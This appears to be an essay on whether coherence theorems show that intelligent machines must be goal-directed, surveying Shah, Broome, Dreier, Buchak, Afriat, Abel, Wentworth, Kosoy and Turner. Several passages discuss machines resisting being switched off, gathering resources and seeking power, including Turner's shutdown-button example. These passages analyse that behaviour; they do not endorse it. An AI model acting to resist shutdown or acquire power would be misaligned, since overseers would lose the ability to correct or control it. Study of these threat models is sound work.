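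Whether his complaint about hindsight holds depends on what the observer knows. Someone who has the thermostat's wiring diagram can say in advance that switching on at 66 will score 1, so they can use the function to predict behaviour, but only behaviour they could already predict from the diagram. Someone who has only watched the thermostat through a run of mild winters could write down a function that rates the history they saw above all others, but they couldn't use it to predict what the thermostat will do in a hard frost.

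## What follows if every behaviour maximises some utility

Shah used the 0/1 utility to attack an argument about machines far more intelligent than people. According to that argument, if such a machine left itself open to a money pump, as the pizza diner did, and we could spot the mistake, then so could the machine. So we should expect it to look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people think that expected utility maximisers are dangerous, because a capable one with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous damage. If both claims are right, any sufficiently intelligent machine will be dangerous, whatever its builders intended.

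*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* targets the step from maximising utility to having a goal. A reply from 2019, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, sets out Shah's reasoning roughly like this:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So from the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function, it does not follow that its behaviour is goal-directed.

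The reasoning is valid. If everything has some property, we can't tell from knowing that a thing has it whether the thing also has a rarer one. Everyone has a birthday, so having a birthday doesn't show that someone plays the violin. The 0/1 utility establishes the first premise, and a constant utility covers any case it misses.

Shah supports the second premise with examples and relies on intuition to judge what counts as goal-directed. Besides the robot that twitches at random, he describes an agent that always takes the action that starts with the letter "A". Neither seems to have a goal, so trying to money-pump them would be as pointless as trying it on the rock.

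Saying that the robot does have a goal, namely to twitch exactly as it does, rejects the second premise only by changing how we use the word. People who worry about goal-directed machines expect them to do things like gather resources and resist being switched off, and the robot does neither. If we replace "goal-directed" with "inclined to gather resources", the second premise is plainly true. AI Impacts likewise holds that the dispute isn't just about the word, because the two sides expect different things to happen.

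Another objection is that the robot isn't intelligent, so we can't learn anything from it about machines that are. Shah replies that it could be intelligent, because it might contain a part that predicts the world very accurately and works out how to change it, but isn't connected to the motors. If we say that a system that never uses its knowledge isn't really intelligent, we make having goals part of the definition of intelligence, and we then have to ask whether people could build useful machines that lack intelligence in this sense. Shah fully agrees that nobody would build his robot. He claims only that "it is intelligent" doesn't entail "it has goals" without further facts about the world, such as what people want machines for.

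He also thinks the worry about slightly wrong goals applies only to some utility functions. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and someone mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows.

### What the axioms require in a world without chance

If everything maximises some utility function, it is puzzling that von Neumann and Morgenstern needed four axioms to prove that an agent does. Shah's explanation is that most of the axioms are about probabilities, which his construction doesn't use because it assumes that each action leads to a known history.

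In a world without chance, every option is a certain outcome. Continuity and independence concern mixing outcomes with different probabilities, so they have nothing to apply to. That leaves completeness and transitivity. Shah mentions only transitivity, presumably because an observer can always fill in a complete ranking. Suppose a system could bring about any of five histories and brings about the third. We can put the third at the top and tie the other four below it. This ranking is complete and transitive, and the utilities 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 represent it.

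To show that the system's preferences are circular, we would need to see the same option in more than one choice. We can tell that the pizza diner's preferences are circular because she is offered mushroom pizza twice. But a system has only one whole history, so we never see it rank that history against the others a second time.

Shah later made another argument from the deterministic case. A machine that would be dangerous in our world would presumably be just as dangerous in a deterministic world that it could predict perfectly. In that world, the theorem implies little more than that the machine's preferences are transitive. It would be very strange if we could infer that a machine will kill everyone from the fact that it chooses A over C whenever it chooses A over B and B over C.

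Shah suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so without any axioms we would need to list 45 choices. If preferences are transitive, one ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies all four axioms, ten numbers determine its choice between any two lotteries.

Assigning a utility to each of ten outcomes saves a lot of work when the same ten come up again and again. It saves no work if outcomes are whole histories, because each new decision then brings new outcomes that need their own utilities.

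Adding randomness to the world doesn't solve the problem, because Dewey's version of the 0/1 utility makes a deterministic policy optimal however likely each observation is. Where the claim loses its content depends on what counts as an outcome.

### When two outcomes count as the same

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and her host gets the other. Offered a big apple or an orange, she takes the apple. Offered the orange or a small apple, she takes the orange. But offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices go in a circle, like the pizza diner's, but there is nothing wrong with them. If we count taking the big apple and leaving an orange as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving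 a small one, the first goes at the top of her ranking and the second at the bottom, and her choices no longer go in a circle.

Fine individuation takes this to the limit, counting outcomes as different whenever they differ in any detail, including how they came about. Some of this is common sense. AI Impacts notes that people don't worry about returning from a holiday with less money, though this could be described as being money-pumped. They paid for the trip, and having taken it makes being home afterwards a different outcome from never having left.

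It is hard to know when to stop splitting outcomes into finer ones. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. If we split "home" into "home, without being a coward" and "home, as a coward", his preferences become transitive.

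Herb is an investor who cares only about returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat. He seems confused, yet his preferences become transitive if we split "Fiat" into "Fiat, when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat, when the alternative is Volkswagen". We can make any circular preferences transitive in this way.

Broome used this problem against moderate Humeans in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, think that no preference is irrational on its own, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferences that form a circle. Broome argued that they can't hold both views. To stop people like Herb from splitting outcomes, they would have to say that some differences between outcomes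 don't justify a preference, which would mean calling some preferences irrational on their own.

Broome was willing to call some preferences irrational. On his principle, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes an outcome worse, so Maurice can split "home" into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Herb presumably can't split "Fiat", because his returns don't depend on which other shares he could have bought.

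Filipović objects that this principle gives no clear answer in slightly harder cases. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant way, we need to know whether he can rationally treat staying home after refusing as a different outcome, which is what the principle was meant to determine.

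Broome's principle would rule out the usual 0/1 utility for the twitching robot. It isn't rational to prefer a left twitch at noon to a right one, so histories that differ only in this way would have to get the same number. But the principle would still allow a utility function that gives every history the same number, and the robot maximises that function. So even a strict rule about outcomes lets us say that everything maximises utility, unless we also require a system to prefer some things to others.

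### Dreier's test

In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier hoped to show that decision theory could explain much of what practical rationality is, and he found Humean views attractive. But he saw that distinguishing options very finely threatens to make the theory's axioms trivial. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. We can't conclude that her preferences are circular, because Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are available at different times and may differ in other ways that matter to her. Dreier concluded that no behaviour could reveal intransitive preferences. Shah read the paper after writing his post and said that it had basically all of the post's technical content.

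Dreier's solution relies on preferences that nobody could act on. We ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative is Rome. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down. But he can imagine it. If his new ranking is genuine, he should prefer staying at home, since he prefers it to Rome when staying at home isn't cowardly, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. If he had never noticed that his preferences were circular, or doesn't care which alternative he is turning down, Dreier would call them irrational.

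People can fail the test, so transitivity isn't completely empty. But Filipović points out that Herb could pass it. He might sincerely prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, and his choices would seem no less confused. Mamou adds that we need to know which outcome to ask about. Someone might have the same circular preferences as Maurice because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. In that case we should split Rome into two outcomes, according to whether home was the alternative, and Dreier's question about mountaineering is about the wrong outcome.

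A more basic difficulty is that Dreier's test needs someone who can imagine a choice and report a preference. The rock and the twitching robot can't do this, so we have only their behaviour, and Dreier agrees that behaviour can't reveal circular preferences.

Mamou thinks decision theory takes for granted a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, so the theory can't be used to judge whether the description is right. This seems sensible for people, although Herb does care about which shares are on offer together. But it gives an odd result for a rock. If the rock cares about nothing, the right description of its situation doesn't distinguish between any outcomes, so the only utility function left is a constant.

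### Buchak and Pettigrew on risk

Fine individuation also comes up in a debate about risk. According to a review of Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, there are three ways to respond to choices like those in Allais's problem: give up expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak gives up the theory and proposes risk-weighted expected utility instead, which lets an agent give extra weight to what happens in the worse cases.

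In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak illustrates this with an agent called Rhoda. To value a gamble with two outcomes, Rhoda starts with the utility of the worse one and adds the possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability. A coin-toss bet that yields utility 100 or 0 is therefore worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her. The bet's expected utility is 50, but she would turn it down for a certain 30.

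Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He assigns utilities to an outcome together with the gamble that produced it. Winning contributes 25 to the value of Rhoda's bet and has a probability of 0.5, so winning 100 *in this bet* gets a new utility of 25 / 0.5 = 50, and losing gets 0. The ordinary expected utility of the bet is now 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25, which is what the bet is worth to Rhoda.

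Buchak had doubted that any redescription could do this consistently without leaving too much open. If we describe outcomes as finely as possible and nothing outside the theory limits the utilities, we can attribute many utility functions, and any probabilities, to the same person. We can then easily call the thermostat a utility maximiser, but we can't work out what it believes. Buchak grants that Pettigrew's method avoids this problem and gives a consistent answer.

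Her remaining objection is that the new utilities don't correspond to anything recognisable in Rhoda's preferences. In one of her examples, a gamble has a 30 per cent chance of a bad outcome, a 30 per cent chance of a middling one and a 40 per cent chance of a good one. Subtracting the same amount from all of Rhoda's original utilities makes no difference to her choices, but it changes the order of the new ones:

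| Original utilities (bad, middling, good) | New utilities (bad, middling, good) |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences, but the good outcome comes last in row one, second in row two and first in row three. According to Buchak, the new numbers mix up how much Rhoda values an outcome with how much she minds risk.

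Pettigrew had a further reason to prefer the orthodox theory. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) argues that someone who violates expected utility theory has preferences that don't match her own estimates of what her options are worth. Buchak replies that Rhoda wants to rank her options, not estimate how each will turn out, and that she cares more about getting the bad cases right.

Even if Buchak is right about the new utilities, they are more informative than the 0/1 utility. Once we know Rhoda's original utilities and how she weights probabilities, we can calculate the new utilities for a gamble she has never seen and predict her choice, and that prediction could be wrong. So distinguishing outcomes finely doesn't make the claim that she maximises utility empty unless we can also choose the utilities afterwards to fit whatever she did.

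### Two utilities for a rock

Suppose the rock from the hillside is now on a road, and a lorry crushes it at noon. A rock doesn't strictly act, but we can treat lying still as its action and rolling aside as an alternative. Compare the 0/1 utility with a utility equal to the number of seconds the rock is intact that day.

| What happens | 0/1 utility | Seconds intact |
|---|---|---|
| The rock lies still and the lorry crushes it at noon | 1 | 43,200 |
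| The rock lies still and the lorry misses | 1 | 86,400 |
| The rock rolls aside before noon and survives | 0 | 86,400 |

Under the 0/1 utility, the rock already has the highest possible score. It gets 1 for lying still whether or not the lorry crushes it, so it has no reason to protect itself. If anything, it has a reason not to, since rolling aside would reduce its score to 0. It also has no reason to become an agent, because as an agent it could at best keep lying still and get the same score.

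We have no evidence that the rock wants to spend as many seconds as possible intact, since it lay in the road and did nothing. If it did want this, losing 43,200 seconds to the lorry would give it a reason to roll aside, and a reason to become something that could see lorries coming.

If the rock couldn't move, lying still was the best it could do to survive, but also the best it could do to get crushed as early as possible. With only one option, every utility function fits the rock equally well. If we instead count rolling aside as an option, the rock did badly at surviving. Either way, its behaviour doesn't favour the utility function that would give it a reason to change.

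The rock has no reason to become an agent, even if we grant that having a utility function is a way of caring about something. The argument that it has such a reason needs two premises. The first is that the rock maximises a utility function, which is true of the 0/1 utility. The second is that anything that maximises a utility function has a reason to protect itself and get better at maximising, which is plausible only for utilities like seconds intact, which the rock could score higher on by changing. No single utility function makes both premises true.

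As with the twitching robot, the utility function's role inside the system also matters. A capable planner determined to lie in the road until noon might resist anyone who tried to move it at eleven, but the rock would not.

### Objections and replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called it wildly misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. He argued that coherence theorems start from some notion of outcomes and resources, and that Shah's construction works only with an uninteresting one. With a more natural notion, the theorems have many implications. Even a bacterium needs to use limited energy efficiently, so Wentworth expected coherence theorems to yield substantive predictions about how *E. coli* swims in search of food. Those predictions might be false, in which case we would learn something about the bacterium or about the selection pressures that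 shaped it.

Shah agreed with most of this. He said that when we study a particular system, it is often obvious what to count as a limited resource, and the theorems then have content. He was objecting to people who skip that step and argue only from "it is intelligent" or "it is coherent".

Wentworth also thought the construction worked less well if we specify a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that maximising expected utility isn't vacuous in that case, though he didn't think this affected his main conclusion. He may have conceded more than he had to, because the 0/1 utility fits a system's whole policy, including what it would do in those situations. Wentworth's point does work against a utility function that just ranks the observed history above all others. Counterfactuals also help us test a utility function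 that someone has proposed in advance. If someone claims that a beetle wants to stay intact, we can ask what it would do if a lorry were coming.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted Shah's core argument but thought he was attacking a claim its supposed defenders hadn't made. On her reading, they start with an agent that already has goals and conclude that it must maximise expected utility, which makes expected utility the right mathematical model for it. Shah denies the converse, that anything maximising expected utility must have goals, so both can be right. Kosoy added that even her version doesn't tell us much unless we restrict the utility function further, and that researchers should look for better assumptions.

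Shah replied that people came away from well-known talks and essays believing the claim, whether or not anyone had explicitly made it. He thought the theorems described how a goal-directed agent should think and didn't support the prediction that such agents will exist. Kosoy also understood him to be recommending that people solve the problem by building machines without goals, and doubted that this would work. Shah said he no longer believed that, if he ever had.

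Other people disputed the title of Shah's post. One reviewer pointed out that "coherence arguments" might include the argument that you shouldn't hand over unlimited money for nothing, which seems to involve having goals. Shah suggested that "coherence theorems" might be clearer, but he also questioned the example. He might give someone unlimited money because he valued their happiness or thought they would use it better than he would. A later commenter called the title false but accepted the narrower point in the text. Another defended it, arguing that if an agent perfectly satisfies its own preferences, we can hardly call it incoherent just because those preferences aren't about future outcomes. If we defined "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes", coherent agents would have goals, but mostly because of the definition.

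The title seems right if "coherence" means satisfying the axioms for some choice of outcomes, but misleading if it means what people usually call coherent behaviour.

By the end of their exchange, Wentworth thought that he and Shah basically agreed, although he still worried that many readers now thought coherence arguments rarely apply to real systems. Both accept that the theorems can't show that something has goals without an added assumption about which outcomes matter to it, and that we can learn something from them once we add one. That assumption is easy to defend for a bacterium that needs food. If all we know about a machine is that it is intelligent, Shah thinks we would need another argument, such as one about how people train it or what they want it to do.

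## Limiting what a utility function may depend on

Economists usually decide in advance what counts as an outcome. If they assume that a shopper cares only about how much of each good she takes home, they can use her receipts to check whether she maximises utility.

### What receipts can show

Suppose a shop sells apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs £1 and a pear £2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for £5. On Tuesday an apple costs £2 and a pear £1, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for £5. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost her only £4.

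No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit fits these choices. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket plus an extra apple for £5, but she bought Monday's basket, so Monday's must have strictly higher utility than Tuesday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket plus an extra pear for £5, so Tuesday's must also have strictly higher utility than Monday's.

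Economists say that a shopper reveals a preference for basket A over basket B if she bought A when she could have afforded B, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that, if she reveals a preference for A over B, A did not cost less than B when she bought B. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some "locally non-satiated" utility function fits the purchases. A utility function is locally non-satiated if near every basket there is another that the shopper strictly prefers (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). This condition matters because it excludes the constant utility function, which fits any list of purchases.

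The theorem also provides a way to do the check. We look for a utility φ for each purchase and a positive number λ, roughly the value of an extra pound that day, such that for any two purchases s and t,

φ(s) ≤ φ(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − amount spent at t).

For our shopper, this gives φ(Tuesday) ≤ φ(Monday) − λ(Monday) and φ(Monday) ≤ φ(Tuesday) − λ(Tuesday). Adding the two inequalities gives λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday) ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

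If she had bought the £4 basket each day, φ = 0 and λ = 1 would work for both purchases. Her utility from a apples and p pears could then be the smaller of a + 2p − 4 and 2a + p − 4. This function predicts that if both fruits cost £1 and she has £4 to spend, she will buy two of each. If she buys something else, she could still be maximising utility, because other functions also fit the first two purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that no finite list of purchases can show that a shopper's utility isn't continuous, increasing and concave, because if any utility function fits the list in Afriat's sense, so does one with these properties.

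The test also needs prices to vary. Someone who always faced the same prices and spent her whole budget could never fail it.

We can remove the shopper's conflict by treating an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as different goods, which is fine individuation again. She then never chose between the same two baskets twice, and she may just have wanted pears on Monday and apples on Tuesday. Economists sometimes distinguish goods by date deliberately. In work on saving, for example, *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) treats an outcome as a series of dated amounts of consumption. The test still works there if people make several choices among amounts on the same dates.

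Whether we should count the same fruit on different days as different options depends on the shopper. We should if she was ill on Monday and could only stomach pears. If nothing changed overnight, we can reasonably assume her tastes didn't either. We can conclude from her receipts that she doesn't maximise a utility function of the kind we assumed, but not whether she is confused or our assumption was wrong.

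### States and trajectories

Most systems don't buy things, so we need some other list of outcomes. One option is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at one moment. In 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered whether this restriction would save the argument that Shah had criticised.

Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about where she is and how much money she has, she has wasted $150. But if her utility can depend on her trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, the money may not be wasted, because she may value the round trip itself.

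A utility function that depends only on the state of the world can't express many ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not settle whether she succeeded, because people can lose or forge the records. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of someone who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. That person would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Many people also care about how they act, and would rather not lie even if they were sure to get away with it.

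Trajectories can represent all these goals, but they are too permissive, because they let the 0/1 utility back in.

Restricting utility to states can also be too permissive. The traveller comes home slightly older and perhaps sunburnt, so if her utility can depend on such details, she never returned to the state she started in. Similarly, if a thermostat records every switch in a logbook, the state of the logbook contains the thermostat's history. A utility function over states can then give 1 to the entries that the thermostat's policy would produce and 0 to any others. The restriction therefore excludes something only if different histories can lead to the same state, which requires ignoring some details.

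Ngo raised a similar problem about beliefs. A system acts on what it believes, and we can't work out its beliefs from its behaviour. If we may attribute any beliefs we like, we can explain the traveller's circular trip by saying that at each stop she expected to find a fortune at the next one. We could require her beliefs to be reasonable, but people disagree about which beliefs are reasonable. Ngo concluded that it was better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

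Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about decision theory, suggested instead treating two trajectories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish them. No such process is likely to distinguish the exact orders in which Shah's robot could twitch, so no utility function could favour the order it happens to produce. This seems a sensible way to describe a machine shaped by such a process, since the process would not have selected for preferences between outcomes it doesn't distinguish. It is harder to justify for a machine that nobody optimised.

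### Adding up rewards over time

Shah's version of the 0/1 utility scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually works the same way. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier.

A sum of this kind can't represent everything the author might want. Suppose she can have either 999 years with a reader for certain, or a coin toss between a thousand such years and none. If each year with a reader scores 1, and we ignore discounting, the first option scores 999 and the second scores 500 on average. An author who cares only about an unbroken thousand years would still choose the coin toss.

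But if we score actions as Shah did, a Markov reward can still make any single deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. The thermostat meets this condition if the state includes whether the heating is already on. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) note a small exception in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which is that no reward can make a policy strictly better than another that differs only in what it does in a state that neither ever reaches.

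But a designer may find several policies acceptable and want a reward that makes each of them optimal and every other policy worse. Abel and colleagues prove that for some sets of policies no Markov reward does this. In a version of one of their examples, a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each it can beep or stay silent. Its owner wants it to beep in exactly one of them and doesn't mind which. Let a be what beeping in the first room adds to the robot's total reward, compared with silence, and b what beeping in the second adds.

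| Where the robot beeps | Acceptable? | Total, relative to silence |
|---|---|---|
| First room only | Yes | a |
| Second room only | Yes | b |
| Both rooms | No | a + b |
| Neither room | No | 0 |

Both acceptable policies score higher than silence only if a and b are positive. But then beeping in both rooms scores higher than either acceptable policy. A reward for each step can't represent the fact that the right action in one room depends on what the robot does in the other.

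Using more than one reward avoids this problem. The owner could have one reward for beeping and another for silence, and accept only policies that earn some of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

Tasks that a single reward can't express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets couldn't be expressed with a single reward. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

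So there may be no Markov reward that captures what an owner wants. Some Markov reward still trivially makes a particular thermostat's behaviour optimal, because the thermostat has only one policy. Abel and colleagues have good practical reasons for studying Markov rewards. Many disciplines use a number for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and rewards that depend on long histories are hard to learn. These are reasons for an engineer to use such a reward, but they don't show that a given animal or machine values things this way.

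### Caring only about how things end

The reward function that fits the thermostat rewards it immediately for each action. Wentworth and David Lorell studied the case without immediate rewards in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). In their setting, each action leads to a known next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has value. The policy may depend on the current state and the time.

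Suppose a system can get from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in A, it stays there although it could have reached B, so A must be at least as good as B. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A, so the two are equally good. This holds for every pair of states, so only a constant utility function fits. A rock on flat ground behaves this way if we treat it as able to move. It stays wherever we put it, so it can't be maximising any preference about where it ends up.

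The general proof works backwards from the final states. A state's value at a given time is the value of the best final state the system can still reach from it. Suppose that, at the same step, the policy moves to A rather than B from one state, and to B rather than A from another. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. Such equalities can form chains, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy fits only a constant utility function exactly when these chains connect all the final states.

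The theorem still allows a non-constant utility function for the rock on the hillside. Suppose the rock can be on a ledge, on the slope or in the valley. It stays put on the ledge and in the valley, but from the slope it rolls down to the valley. The ledge and the valley must have equal utility, but the slope can have less, so utilities of 1 for the ledge and the valley and 0 for the slope fit perfectly. The theorem does exclude non-constant utilities for the rock on flat ground, though neither rock seems to want anything.

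If we allow rewards at earlier steps, any policy is optimal again, because we can make the reward for the next action large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. We can produce any field we like by placing charges freely, but where there are no charges, the field has to obey strict laws. Likewise, they expect coherence to be informative about a system when the system acts for the sake of things far in the future.

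Wentworth and Lorell also point out that nobody has to offer the system any trades, since the world presents it with choices anyway. If the system isn't perfect but always gets within some small amount of the best possible value, the values that would have to be equal for a perfect system need only be close. A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the system always knows which state it is in. They say the proof would fail completely if the system were uncertain about this.

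A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligent machine to fall into the restricted class. To the commenter, people seemed to switch between a claim that is hard to deny, that some utility function represents the machine, and a frightening claim they hadn't argued for. I think this complaint is fair. The restriction suits a chess program that picks moves only for their effect on the result of the game, but it is less suitable for a person deciding whether to lie.

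Wentworth has suggested a reason to expect many distant aims to depend mainly on the same few resources. In a strategy game, a player can build, destroy or move almost anything given enough time, but doing so uses resources. What she can achieve by an hour from now therefore depends mainly on a few totals, such as how much gold she has, and much less on where each soldier is standing. If she pays 300 gold for a tower she could have bought for 200, and gains nothing else by it, she has probably made a mistake whatever her distant aims are.

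Part of the justification here comes from how the game works, so we need to know less about the player. But we still need to know that she has long-term aims, and what counts as a resource depends on the circumstances. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, points out that money is useless to someone alone in another star system, while having time to live is still useful.

### What an experiment could detect

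Kosoy proposed another restriction in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). Agents can care about things they don't see. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but someone could check it. Kosoy contrasts Alice's concern with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing that anyone could observe.

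To allow the first kind of concern and exclude the second, Kosoy defines a state by its observable consequences. An "instrumental state" specifies how likely each series of observations would be for every way the agent could act from now on. Two situations with all the same probabilities are the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each such state. It must be continuous, and it must assign a probabilistic mixture of states the probability-weighted average of their rewards.

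Kosoy proves that a reward function is of this kind if and only if the agent could carry out some experiment whose result equals, on average, the reward for the state it was in when the experiment began. The experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants a closed box to contain paperclips and uses levers on the outside to shape scrap metal within. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the equipment inside move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To have any paperclips, the machine has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and value things it can't see.

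An instrumental reward can't depend on whether the system followed its policy in the past unless doing so left a trace that an experiment could find. If we let the reward also depend on the observed history, we can make any policy optimal for an agent with any beliefs. Kosoy says that being optimal for a purely instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition", but doesn't prove how much it excludes. The condition doesn't exclude the rock, because a constant reward is instrumental. The thermostat with a logbook may also satisfy it, since an experimenter could read the book.

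The restriction also rules out some sensible goals. A bodyguard robot might step in front of a bullet to save its client. If we represent its death by a blank observation that repeats forever, every way of dying leads to the same instrumental state and gets the same reward, so the robot can't prefer a death that saves the client to one that achieves nothing. Kosoy considers several ways to fix this, such as allowing rewards that no experiment could detect after the robot's death, but then we lose the guarantee that the robot can learn what to do.

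### Keeping options open

Turner instead asked what most utility functions of a given kind would favour. The underlying idea is instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Thorstad describes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* as roughly the claim that agents with many different goals will find power useful and therefore pursue it.

In a slightly altered version of Turner's example, a machine sees four pixels and has five buttons. Four of the buttons each flip one pixel, and the fifth does nothing. The machine presses one button at each of fifty steps. If it presses button 1 first, all the buttons stop working for good, which we can think of as the machine switching itself off. If it presses button 2 first, the buttons all keep working.

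Suppose utility depends only on the final state, including whether the buttons still work. Pressing button 1 first leaves the switched-off state as the only possible final state, while pressing button 2 first leaves sixteen others. Any seventeen different utilities can be assigned to these states in many ways. The switched-off state gets the highest utility in one seventeenth of the assignments, and button 2 is better in the rest. If some of the utilities are equal, button 2 is at least as good in at least sixteen seventeenths of the assignments.

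| What utility may depend on | Possibilities after button 1 | Possibilities after button 2 | Share of arrangements in which button 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| Every image the machine sees | 1 | 5⁴⁹ | At least 5⁴⁹/(5⁴⁹ + 1) |
| Every image and every press | 5⁴⁹ | 5⁴⁹ | No tendency either way |

The last row differs because a machine that has switched itself off can still press the dead buttons, and each series of presses now counts as a different history. For every utility function that favours button 1, swapping the two sets of histories gives a utility function that favours button 2. Turner concludes that the best behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind will look like random twitching. So we can't infer that a machine will try to survive just from knowing that it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over full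 histories of actions and observations. If its preferences are about final states and it acts on them well, we have some evidence that it will try to survive, at least in worlds like this one.

Something similar happens in chess programs that search ahead and give positions completely random scores. In an experiment that the researchers Beal and Smith described, versions that searched further ahead consistently beat versions that searched less far. They tended to choose moves that left their pieces freer to move. Leaving aside the opponent's replies, the reason is that the best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few. For n numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the highest averages n/(n + 1), which is about 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. A move that leads to more positions is therefore more likely to lead to one with a very high score.

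In both cases, something looks for the option with the highest score. Counting utility functions doesn't show that a real system does this, or that people would choose its utility function by shuffling numbers. Turner later called the technical claims correct but practically irrelevant to AI alignment, partly because real policies aren't optimal and partly because a machine's training reward need not be its goal. The hillside rock also fits a utility function over final states, but it doesn't look for ways to keep its options open before rolling into the valley.

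## Telling agents from devices by the length of their descriptions

We can describe the rock on the hillside as maximising a utility function over final states, but "it rolls until something stops it" predicts the same behaviour with less effort. For a chess program, the description in terms of a goal is the shorter one. Nobody could list the program's reply to every position, but "it tries to win" is only four words long and predicts much of its play.

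This suggests a test in which utility can depend on anything, but every detail adds to the length of the description. A system is an agent if "it pursues goal G" describes its behaviour more briefly than a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs, and a device otherwise.

### Counting bits

The usual measure of a description's length is Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces the thing described. Changing the programming language changes this number by at most a constant, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another, but the constant can be large. No general method can find the shortest program, so in practice people use a short one.

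Suppose the rule "stay put" takes 10 bits and fully describes how a rock behaves on flat ground. To describe the rock as pursuing a goal, we need the goal and a planner, a program that works out which actions best achieve a given goal. If the planner takes 500 bits and the goal "be where you are now" takes 10, the total is 510. The planner makes the description longer without saving any bits elsewhere, so the rock is a device.

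Now suppose a system solves mazes. Each maze has 100 cells, and in each cell the system would go up, down, left or right, which takes 2 bits to record. A table of its moves in 30 mazes takes 30 × 100 × 2 = 6,000 bits. If the system always takes the shortest route to the green square, we can replace the table with the 500-bit planner and the 10-bit goal "reach the green square", for a total of about 510 bits. (Both descriptions take the layout of the mazes as given.) For two mazes the table would be shorter, at 400 bits, but for three or more it would be longer. We can also use the planner to predict what the system will do in a thirty-first maze, which the table doesn't cover.

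We still save bits if the system makes some mistakes. If it goes the wrong way in 30 of the 3,000 cells, we can list the exceptions, using about 12 bits to identify each cell and 2 for the direction. That adds 420 bits and brings the total to 930.

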